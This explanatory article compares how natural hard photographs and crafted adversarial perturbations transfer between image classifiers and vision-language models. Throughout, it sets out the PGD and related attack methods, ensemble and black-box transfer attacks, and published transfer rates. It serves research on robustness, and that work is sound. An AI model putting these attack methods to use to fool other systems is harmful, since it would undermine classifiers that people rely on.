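# Do natural hard images fool other models more reliably than adversarial perturbations?

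## What are hard photographs, crafted perturbations and transfer?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "dragonfly" or "manhole cover". Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. They classify most ordinary photographs correctly, but some pictures fool them. A natural hard image is an unaltered photograph that people label correctly but a given classifier gets wrong. A crafted perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, which an attacker computes from a classifier's gradients to make it err. Hard photographs and perturbed images often also fool other classifiers with different designs and separate training, which researchers call transfer. Transfer matters for security because an attacker can prepare a picture on one classifier and use it against another that they cannot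 inspect. It is also relevant to understanding what classifiers learn from photographs.

### Classifiers and the photographs they learn from

A classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers. A standard digital photograph stores three brightness values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. The network multiplies and adds these values through many layers, using constants called weights, to produce one score per class. A final operation, softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The class with the highest number is the classifier's answer, and that number is its confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

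Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error that is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability and high when it does not. For each batch of photographs, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall with a slight change to each weight. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

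Most experiments on transfer use images from two collections. One is ImageNet, which holds more than 14 million photographs. Classifiers are usually trained on the part of it used in a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this part as having 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and each has a single label, which paid online workers checked. When the organizers checked 1,500 test photographs by hand, they found five wrong labels. A classifier's apparent mistake on ImageNet is therefore occasionally an error in the label or a correct name for another object in the picture. This is why the definition of a natural hard image includes what people see in it.

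CIFAR-10 is much smaller. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The images are split evenly among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image consists of only 3,072 numbers, so experiments that train many networks from scratch often use CIFAR-10.

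The networks come in two main designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and combines the responses layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and relates all the patches to one another, much as a language model relates the words of a text. Each design includes architecture families, which are groups of networks built on the same plan, such as the ResNet and VGG families of convolutional networks.

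### Searching for a failure and making one

One way to find images that fool a classifier is to search a large pool of unaltered photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) did this in *Natural Adversarial Examples* to build ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs filtered to fool ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They report that ResNet-50 labels one photograph of a dragonfly a manhole cover with 99% confidence. Human reviewers confirmed that the photograph was clear and its dragonfly label valid. Some photographs in the set are hard for people too, since the researchers put human accuracy at about 90%.

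The other way is to take a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and compute a change that makes it give the wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They raised or lowered every pixel value in a picture of a panda by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the altered copy looks the same as the original to a person. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture.

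Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than crafted perturbations do. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect of crafted perturbations on deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They compared these perturbations with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network still classified 51% of the digits correctly when the noise was so strong that people could hardly read them. Crafted perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero in the networks they were crafted for.

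Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size *m*. If an attacker shifts every value by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the total rises by ε × *m* × *n*. This effect grows with the number of pixel values, even though no value moves by more than ε. With random noise, the increases and decreases in the total cancel on average.

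An attacker who computes a perturbation has the original photograph for comparison and knows exactly which change caused the failure. A natural hard image has no such original, so when ResNet-50 misclassifies the dragonfly, it takes further experiments to establish whether the background, the lighting or the texture caused the error.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard method for computing a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. It turns the machinery of training around: the weights stay fixed, and the program changes the pixels so as to raise the loss. One step of the procedure is

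$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here *x* with the superscript *t* is the image after *t* steps, *y* is the correct label, *L* is the loss, α is the step size, and ε is the largest change that the attacker allows. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which brings the image back within that limit. In words, the program does the following:

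1. Start from the photograph, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Its sign is positive where a slightly higher value would raise the loss and negative where a slightly lower one would.
4. Move every value by α in the direction of its sign, ignoring how large the gradient is.
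5. Pull back any value that has moved further than ε from the original photograph, and keep all values in the valid range of 0 to 255.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε set to 8, on the scale of 0 to 255. Seven steps of 2 could change a pixel value by 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. A single step with α equal to ε is the fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda image that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon. The method is fast, but Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that it was not designed to find the smallest possible change, and that many small steps give better results.

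To see how much the random start matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of five images. For each image, the final losses were similar, but the perturbations were far apart and nearly perpendicular to one another. One photograph therefore has many different perturbations that work about equally well on the model used to compute them. The formula involves only that model, so it doesn't ensure that they work equally well on others.

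The limit ε applies to the size of the change, and a norm is a way of measuring that size. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, the change has an l-infinity size of 8 and an l2 size of about 443. An l2 limit of 443 would also let the attacker change just three values from 0 to 255. A small l-infinity limit thus permits only faint changes, though they can cover the whole image, while an l2 limit also permits strong changes to a few values. The formula above is for l-infinity; for l2, the projection shortens the whole change to the permitted length.

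Studies use quite different limits. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review more than a hundred transfer attacks and test them at an l-infinity limit of 16 levels out of 255, which they describe as common practice. The main experiments in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) use a limit of 4. Some limit is necessary because otherwise the attacker could change what the picture shows. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can move each value by more than half its range can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey.

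PGD also helps defend models. Adversarial training perturbs each training image to fool the current model, usually with PGD, and trains the model to label the perturbed image correctly. Researchers call the result a robust model, although it mainly resists perturbations similar in kind and size to those used in training.

### Source models, target models and how to count transfer

In a transfer experiment, a researcher finds a hard image or computes a perturbation on one model, the source, then tries the same image on a different model, the target. Many researchers call these the "surrogate" and the "victim". Under the usual rules for perturbations, as described in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker has access to the source model's design, weights and gradients but not the target's, and cannot query the target before finishing the perturbation.

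The transfer rate is the share of images fooling the source model that also fool the target model. If 200 images fool the source and 80 of those also fool the target, the rate is 40%. Many published figures measure something else. Wang and colleagues divide the number of images that fool the target by the number they perturbed, whether or not those images fooled the source. The two measures are nearly equal when an attack fools the source on almost every image. Their iterative attack fooled its source, a ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images and the target, a VGG-16, on 36.5%, so the transfer rate must also be close to 36.5%. But their single-step attack fooled the ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images and the VGG-16 on 54.6%. From these two percentages alone, the transfer rate could be anything from about 8% to 100%, depending on how many images fooled both models.

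A second problem is that the target model may misclassify some of the photographs before anyone perturbs them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* avoids this by using only images that every source and target model classifies correctly beforehand. No natural hard image could pass this check, because the source model already misclassifies it. A fair comparison of the two kinds of failure therefore has to define what to count first.

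Untargeted transfer counts any wrong answer by the target model, while targeted transfer counts only the wrong class that the attacker chose. With 1,000 classes, targeted transfer is a far stricter test, because only one of the 999 possible wrong answers counts. To aim at a class, the attacker replaces the correct label in the loss with the chosen one and changes the pixels to lower the loss. (The "target" of a targeted attack is the chosen class, whereas the target model is the model under test.) Nobody chooses a class for a natural hard image, so its transfer is untargeted. Even so, if two models both called the dragonfly a manhole cover, their shared wrong answer would be better evidence of a shared cause than two unrelated ones.

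### Why would separate models share a failure?

One influential answer is that the weakness comes from non-robust features in the data. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary images but that a very small change to the image can reverse. Suppose a faint, fine-grained texture appears more often in a dataset's photographs of cats than in its photographs of dogs. People would not notice the texture and would judge by the ears and tail. But training rewards a classifier for using whatever predicts the label, so it may come to rely on the texture. An attacker can then add or erase the texture by changing pixels by a few brightness levels, while the animal looks the same. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that real datasets contain many such patterns. Two models trained on similar data would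 probably learn similar patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one model would also reverse it for the other.

Transfer could also come from the way networks store what they learn. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that this interference is enough to make a network vulnerable, and that networks with similar patterns of interference are vulnerable to the same attacks. Other failures may be specific to one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights, which there is less reason to expect in another model. Some photographs may also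 be difficult because the object is half hidden or in an unusual setting, so a wide range of classifiers would misclassify them for reasons that have little to do with brittle patterns.

When several models fail on the same input, it is hard to tell whether the cause lies in the data, the models or the image, because models that researchers call independent seldom are. Two ImageNet classifiers can differ in design and in every weight but still have learned from the same 1.3 million photographs. Szegedy and colleagues partly addressed this by training networks on two halves of MNIST with no images in common, and found that perturbations still transferred between them. But both halves came from one collection, so they shared any regularities its makers had built into it.

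## How often do photographs that fool one model fool others?

How often photographs selected because they fool ResNet-50 also fool another model depends heavily on when that model was made. Around 2020, about 98% of them also fooled other standard ImageNet classifiers, but the best models of 2025 misclassify only about 7%. On ordinary test images, which weren't selected for fooling a model, two typical ImageNet classifiers of the 2010s had roughly 70% of their mistakes in common.

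### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by adversarial filtering, keeping only the images that a fixed model gets wrong. They first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion among them would be a serious mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than one they considered forgivable, such as confusing Norwich terriers with Norfolk terriers. They avoided rare classes, classes that often appear as background, such as "valley", and overlapping combinations, such as "bee" and "honeycomb".

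They then downloaded photographs of each class from iNaturalist, a website where people post and label wildlife pictures, and from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's own test set was too small for the purpose, since some classes would have had no images left after filtering. The photographs went through four steps:

1. Two ResNet-50s classified ten crops of each photograph. Both had learned from ImageNet. One had extra training on the 200 chosen classes, and the other simply ignored its outputs for the remaining 800.
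2. The researchers discarded the photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly, or gave the true class more than 15% confidence.
3. They kept at most 15 photographs of any one confusion. Without this cap, a few common confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, would have taken up much of the set.
4. Graduate students who had memorized the classes picked out photographs that were clear, correctly labelled and showed only one of the classes. This took several months.

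For dragonflies, the researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the cap of 15 photographs per wrong answer reduced these to 1,452, and the students chose 80. They could have chosen hundreds more with more time. Because of the cap, the 1,452 photographs must include at least 97 different wrong answers, so the failures were not limited to one or two insects that look like dragonflies.

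A photograph enters ImageNet-A only if two networks misclassify it in all ten crops and both assign the correct class a low probability. A photograph that ResNet-50 narrowly misclassifies would probably be excluded, because the network would classify a slightly different crop correctly. Transfer rates measured on ImageNet-A are therefore likely to be higher than those for a classifier's ordinary mistakes.

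### Results on models outside the filter

Every photograph in ImageNet-A fooled the source models, so a target model's error rate on the set is also its transfer rate. Ordinary classifiers label at least 90% of the usual ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes correctly. Guessing at random among 200 classes would be right 0.5% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues report these results, among others, on ImageNet-A:

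| Target model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.2% | 99% |
| VGG-16 | 2.6% | 97% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% | 98% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 94% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6% | 85% |
| DeiT-small | 19.0% | 81% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 72% |

The researchers trained the ResNet-50 in the table from scratch, so it has the same design as the two networks that filtered the photographs but different weights. It got only 2.17% of the photographs right. This is the most direct test of whether the failures belong to one particular set of weights, and nearly all of them carry over from one training run to another.

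The photographs also fool models from other architecture families. VGG-16, an older and simpler design, did worse on them than ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which are deeper versions of the source model. If the photographs exploited something peculiar to ResNets, the two ResNets should have done worse than VGG-16.

The photographs may also fool other models because they are of an unfamiliar kind, though the dragonfly figures suggest that this is not the main cause. Hendrycks and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the photographs are using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of images by the features a neural network extracts from them. The distance between ImageNet's validation and test sets is about 1, while the distance between ImageNet-A and either of them is about 50. An ImageNet classifier might do badly on any pictures so unlike its training data, whether or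 not they had first fooled a ResNet-50. But the filter threw out 89% of the iNaturalist dragonflies, which means that a ResNet-50 either recognized the insect in at least one crop or gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. That standard is lenient, but it indicates that most pictures from the same website were not hopeless for these networks.

The lower transfer rates at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. Res2Net-50 changes the building blocks of ResNet-50 and does much better, which suggests that the design helps. DeiT-small, a vision transformer with a similar number of weights, beats Res2Net-50 by 4.4 percentage points. But DeiT's training included Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels, and Mixup alone raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by the same amount, from 2.2% to 6.6%. Mixup could therefore account for the whole gap, so the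 comparison does not show that transformers classify these photographs better than convolutional networks do.

Images that fool ResNet-50 need not fool weaker networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-18. A strong model can fail on an example because of a quirk of its own, and a weaker model without that quirk may get the example right. Hendrycks and colleagues point to a filtered test of physical common sense on which the errors of BERT, a language model from Google, did not reliably transfer to the weaker GPT-1. If ImageNet-A consisted mostly of images that exploit quirks of ResNet-50, AlexNet would have scored near its usual accuracy, but it scored 1.8%. The comparison with language is loose because the language filters removed only the easiest examples, whereas ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest.

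### Shared mistakes on ordinary test images

One way to find out how much the filtering matters is to look at mistakes on an unfiltered test set. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied such mistakes to learn why researchers could reuse the same ImageNet test images for years without their models becoming fitted to those particular images. They proposed that the models are very alike.

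One study compared 66 ImageNet classifiers with an average accuracy of 75.6%, including AlexNet, VGG networks, ResNets and DenseNets. Across the 2,145 possible pairs, both models were right or both were wrong on an average of 85% of the images. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%.

These numbers also give an approximate transfer rate. If two models have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and are both right or both wrong on a share *s* of the images, then

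$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + s - 1}{2}$$

If both models have the average error rate of 24.4% and *s* is 0.85, they are both wrong on 16.9% of the images. Dividing this by 24.4% gives a transfer rate of about 69%. If their mistakes were independent, the rate would be 24.4%, because the second model would fail no more often on the first model's failures than on any other image. The 69% is well below the 98% that most contemporary networks had on ImageNet-A, as one would expect if the filter selects thorough failures.

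Mania and colleagues found that all 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. If the models' mistakes had been independent, all 66 would have been right on fewer than one image in a hundred million.

Models also made similar mistakes on CIFAR-10. Mania and colleagues randomly picked 20 networks from an automated search for good designs. The networks had an average accuracy of 96.8%, and pairs of them were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images. By the same formula, about 60% of one network's mistakes were also mistakes for another, compared with about 3% if their mistakes had been independent. But one program generated all 20 designs, so these networks were more closely related than the 66 ImageNet models.

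A stronger model's mistakes transfer to a weaker model more often than the reverse. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) measured, for pairs of the same 66 models, how often the less accurate model is right where the more accurate one is wrong. This was uncommon, and the better the stronger model was, the larger the share of the weaker model's correct answers it also got right. Suppose one classifier is 80% accurate, another is 70% accurate, and they are both right or both wrong on 85% of images. Then both are wrong on 17.5% of images, which is nearly nine tenths of the stronger model's mistakes but less than six tenths of the weaker model's. ImageNet-A fits this pattern, since ResNet-50's failures transferred almost completely to AlexNet and ResNet-18 and less completely to DeiT-base.

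Bad labels cause some of the overlap, because classifiers that read a mislabelled picture correctly are all marked wrong on it. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no object from any ImageNet class. Their accuracy figures imply that about a third of the apparent mistakes of EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, were correct answers. The share must be smaller for the 66 older models, which made far more real mistakes, but bad labels probably raise the 69% somewhat.

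### ImageNet-A and the models of 2025 and 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that their photographs transfer reliably to models that had no part in the filtering. Results published in 2025 limit that conclusion to a generation of models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced a family of image models from Meta that learned from 5.4 billion pictures with accompanying text. Such a model can classify a photograph without any training on ImageNet labels, by checking which written class name fits the picture best, a procedure called zero-shot classification. The largest Perception Encoder labelled 92.6% of ImageNet-A correctly, so the transfer rate from ResNet-50 was 7.4%. The same comparison included two generations of Google's SigLIP, which learned from pictures and text in a similar way:

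| Model | Ordinary ImageNet images | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, base | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP 2, base | 78.2% | 55.0% |
| Perception Encoder, base | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| SigLIP, large | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 92.6% |

(The ordinary images span all 1,000 classes, which is why some models score higher on ImageNet-A, with only 200.)

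The smallest SigLIP has almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images as the average of the 66 classifiers that Mania and colleagues compared. Yet it gets 45% of ImageNet-A right, while the standard convolutional networks of that period mostly scored in single digits. Better general accuracy therefore can't explain the whole improvement. A model can make about as many mistakes as the older classifiers but make many of them on different pictures.

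A model can score well on ImageNet-A without learning from captions. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model trained on images without captions or labels. The researchers kept its weights fixed and trained only a final classification layer on ImageNet. The resulting classifier scored 86.9% on ImageNet-A. Franca, also trained on images alone, scored 56.5% in the same test, although the two models were less than four points apart on ordinary ImageNet images. So recent models still differ widely in how often photographs that fooled ResNet-50 also fool them, and accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to this.

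The best of these scores are about as good as those of older classifiers on ordinary photographs of the same classes, and slightly above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. Most of the photographs therefore contained enough information to identify the object, but a generation of classifiers failed to use it. The photographs came from public websites, so the newer models' huge training sets may include some of them. That could raise the scores, though it would hardly explain why performance improves so steadily with model size.

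Wrong labels may account for part of the remaining 7.4%. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of the 7,500 photographs are mislabeled, while the largest Perception Encoder misses about 555. To get this estimate, they looked only at photographs for which two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a large SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. On the 3,541 such photographs in ImageNet-A, the shared answer contradicted the label 14.8% of the time. On ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes, with corrected labels, the shared answer was wrong only 2.6% of the time. They attributed the difference to bad labels.

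This method assumes that the two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on ImageNet-A than on ordinary images. That is questionable for photographs that researchers selected for their difficulty. If both models misclassify a misleading picture in the same way, the method counts a shared failure as a labelling error. Volkov and colleagues defend their choice of models by saying that the two models' errors are uncorrelated, citing earlier work from their own group. If that is right, the strong overlap among the 66 older classifiers does not extend to every pair of current models. But a lack of correlation on ordinary images would not guarantee the same on ImageNet-A, so 433 may not be a lower bound.

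ImageNet-A is harder for some current systems than for others. The two models gave different answers for the other 3,959 photographs, so at least one of them contradicted the label each time. GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model and classifies ordinary ImageNet images less accurately than SigLIP 2, scoring 77.6% against 89.0% on the corrected labels. Some of the disagreement probably reflects that weakness, and some probably reflects the bad labels.

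### Hard questions for vision-language models

Vision-language models such as GPT-5.4 answer questions about pictures in words, so a test of their failures needs questions as well as photographs. *NaturalBench* (2024) is the closest counterpart to ImageNet-A for these models. It used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which score how well a caption fits a picture. From a collection of captioned photographs, it selected pairs that both models mismatched, for example by scoring a picture as closer to the other picture's caption than to its own. ChatGPT then wrote questions whose answers differ between the two pictures, such as whether two people are looking in the same direction, and human annotators removed the faulty ones. *NaturalBench* repeated the procedure on a second collection with a different version of CLIP, for a total of 7,600 questions in English.

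Each test item combines two pictures with two questions. The main measure, group accuracy, is the share of items for which a model answers all four combinations correctly. People scored 92.1%, and random answers would score about 6%. Of the 55 models tested, most of the open ones scored below 30%. GPT-4o scored 39.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.3% and OpenAI's o3 55.1%. All three have since had several successors.

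Group accuracy, which counts a group as correct only if all four answers are right, makes the gap between o3 and people look larger than it is for single questions. On single questions, o3 was right 86.1% of the time and people 97.5%. A model that misses 14% of questions at random will get all four right about 55% of the time, which matches o3's group accuracy.

*NaturalBench* is weaker evidence of transfer than ImageNet-A in some respects. The source models failed at matching captions and the target models at answering questions, so we can't calculate a transfer rate on a single task. Many of the open models also use a version of CLIP as their visual component and may have inherited its weaknesses. That can't fully explain their failures, though, because models with other visual components, such as InternVL, did about equally badly.

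Much of the failure also has little to do with the photographs, because many models tend to answer "Yes", or to choose option B, whatever the picture shows. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o's answers so that each of the two options appeared twice in every group of four, its group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The model had often ranked the combinations correctly but still answered wrongly because its preference for one reply outweighed the information it had extracted from the image. Two models with the same preference would fail on many of the same items even if they didn't misread the same pictures.

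Newer models still have weaknesses of this general sort. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 58% and 79% on three broad groups of tasks, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 66% and 84%. One of the groups covers language and knowledge, and some of the tests are for image generators, so these are not scores on natural hard images. Low scores for several models also do not show that the models failed on the same items. Mania and colleagues could measure the overlap because they had each model's answer to each image, which a benchmark that reports only totals does not provide.

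## How often do perturbations crafted on one model fool others?

How often a crafted perturbation transfers depends on the attack as much as on the two models. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a plain iterative attack on a ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer on fewer than 8% of images. The strongest method fooled it on 91% under the same limit on pixel changes. In early experiments, most perturbations transferred only within an architecture family. Family still matters a great deal for plain attacks, but much less for the best current methods.

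### Eighteen ImageNet models

Su, Zhang and colleagues made the largest early measurement in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018). They compared 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven architecture families, giving 306 pairs of a source model and a different target model. They started from 1,000 random validation images, left out those the source already misclassified, and perturbed the rest with four attacks. The fast gradient sign method and its iterative version keep the perturbation within a fixed limit ε, while Carlini and Wagner's attack and a variant called EAD-L1 search for the smallest change that makes the source model err.

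With the iterative attack, nearly 100% of untargeted perturbations transferred between networks of different depths within the DenseNet, ResNet and VGG families. Transfer between families was often much lower, although perturbations from VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred well to every other model in the study. Other models' perturbations did not transfer as well to VGG. For example, perturbations from VGG-16 usually fooled Inception-v2, but those from Inception-v2 fooled VGG much less often. Su and colleagues suggest that the other designs grew out of VGG's plain stack of convolutions, though they did not test this. The family pattern was strong enough that they proposed using it to identify the design of a hidden model.

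The near-perfect rates within families come from very strong perturbations. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 brightness levels out of 255. That is almost five times the 16 levels now in common use. Transfer was weaker at limits of 0.1 and 0.2.

Some of the rates also include mistakes that the perturbations did not cause, because Su and colleagues kept photographs that the target model already misclassified and the source model did not. The smallest MobileNet in the study is 41.5% accurate on ImageNet and Inception-v4 is 80.2% accurate, so this MobileNet misclassifies at least 48% of the photographs that Inception-v4 classifies correctly, before anyone perturbs them.

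### Untargeted and targeted transfer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, avoided this problem by using 100 photographs that all five of their ImageNet networks classified correctly. Their main untargeted attack fooled its source on every photograph, so the target's error rate is exactly the transfer rate:

| Source model | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
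|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 87% | 82% | 81% | 89% |
| ResNet-101 | 81% | – | 79% | 79% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | – | 79% | 82% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 83% | 83% | – | 95% |
| GoogLeNet | 61% | 62% | 66% | 81% | – |

Perturbations crafted on the three ResNets fooled the other ResNets no more often than they fooled GoogLeNet. With only 100 photographs, differences of a few points mean little, but an advantage within the family as large as the one in the later study would have been obvious. The two studies used different attacks and different versions of the networks, so it is hard to say why their results differ. In both, VGG-16 was a good source of perturbations that fool other models.

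Targeted attacks almost never transferred to other models. For each photograph, Liu and colleagues chose a wrong class that was far in meaning from the right one. Their attack made the source model give that class every time, but other models gave it for only 0% to 4% of the images.

They then looked at how the five models divide up the space of images. Starting from a photograph of an anemone fish, they moved along two directions, the gradient of VGG-16 and a random direction perpendicular to it, and recorded each model's label at every point. No model gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels on this plane, so an attack that moves in a single direction will rarely reach a particular class.

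The same plane suggests why untargeted perturbations transfer. Across the test photographs, the gradients of different models were almost perpendicular, so the direction that raises the loss fastest differs from model to model. But on the plane around the anemone fish, the regions where the five models gave the correct label had closely matching outlines, so a step that left one model's region usually left the others' too. This evidence comes from one photograph, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't establish how general it is.

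### Size and confidence

Larger perturbations transfer more often. The attacks in the table changed pixel values by a root mean square of about 23 levels. Liu and colleagues could also fool each source model with changes of less than 2 levels, but these transferred poorly. Their plane shows one possible reason. VGG-16 had a small pocket of wrong answers inside the region where it otherwise recognized the fish, and no other model had such a pocket, so a faint perturbation that landed there would fool only VGG-16.

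A perturbation is also more likely to fool another model if it pushes the image well past the source model's decision boundary, the border in image space where the model's answer changes. The target model's boundary will be in a slightly different place, so an image that has only just crossed the source's boundary may not have crossed the target's.

In Carlini and Wagner's attack and in EAD-L1, the attacker controls this margin with a confidence setting, κ (kappa). If *Z* stands for the logits, the class scores before softmax, and *t* for the wrong class that the attack is after, both attacks try to lower

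$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x) - Z_t(x),\ -\kappa\right)$$

This quantity falls until the logit of class *t* exceeds every other logit by κ, and a larger lead makes no further difference. When κ is 0, class *t* only has to tie with its nearest rival. Softmax turns a difference between logits into a ratio of probabilities, so when κ is 40, the wrong class must be e⁴⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) times as probable as its nearest rival.

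Su and colleagues found that raising κ improved the transfer of both attacks, although both still transferred far less than the iterative sign attack. A high κ also makes the attack fail more often on the model it was crafted on. At a κ of 40, it almost never succeeded on one of the MobileNets, even though that network was among the easiest to fool by other measures. Logit ranges differ between networks, so the same κ is harder to reach on some than on others.

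More computation on the source model can reduce transfer. In the same study, untargeted perturbations from the single-step method transferred at least as well as those from the iterative one, and fewer iterations generally worked better than more. Wang and colleagues say the plain iterative attack overfits, because the extra steps fit the perturbation to details of the source model that other models lack.

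### Several source models

An attacker can reduce this overfitting by computing one perturbation against several models at once. Liu and colleagues did this with four of their five networks and tested the result on the fifth. Untargeted transfer rose to between 94% and 100%, even though the perturbations were smaller than before, at about 17 levels. With perturbations of about 30 levels, targeted transfer rose from at most 4% to between 11% and 46%, depending on which network they held out.

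They also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose models and training data they did not know. Of the targeted images crafted on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the photograph, and 2% received labels close to the chosen class. With four source models, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai used its own set of labels, so the researchers judged by eye which ones counted as close.

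A newer comparison suggests that adding source models helps less when they all share one basic design. Wang and colleagues ran an iterative attack with momentum, which carries part of each earlier gradient into the next step. Perturbations crafted on a ResNet-50 alone fooled the vision transformer ViT on 14.5% of images and Swin, another transformer, on 28.1%. Perturbations crafted on four convolutional networks together fooled them on 32.2% and 65.3%. Targeted perturbations, which aim for a specific wrong label, still succeeded less than 1% of the time on each of the benchmark's four transformers when crafted on the same four networks.

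### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, made the first large comparison between the two designs. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, tried three attacks and reported the highest rate. Their ImageNet models included ordinary ResNets, vision transformers (ViT) and Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are convolutional networks that learn from a larger collection of photographs before ImageNet. With a limit of about 16 levels, some of the rates were:

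| Source model | ViT-B | ViT-L | BiT-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | – | 89% | 41% | 44% | 40% |
| ViT-L | 91% | – | 40% | 44% | 41% |
| BiT-50 | 10% | 8% | – | 25% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | 24% | 19% | 55% | – | 87% |
| ResNet-152 | 26% | 22% | 54% | 89% | – |

Perturbations crafted on one ResNet fooled the other on nearly nine images in ten, and the rate was similar between the two transformers. Between a ResNet and a transformer, the rate was less than half as high. The gap was larger on the small images of CIFAR-10, where perturbations were limited to about 8 levels. Perturbations crafted on one ResNet-56 fooled a separately trained ResNet-56 on 86% of images and ViT-L on 5%.

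Perturbations do not always transfer well between models of the same family. In the ImageNet test, the two BiT models fooled each other on only 25% and 28% of images, less often than an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the smaller of them. Image size also matters. When Mahmood and colleagues paired ViT-L with a version of the same network that takes larger images, the rates were 65% in one direction and 43% in the other.

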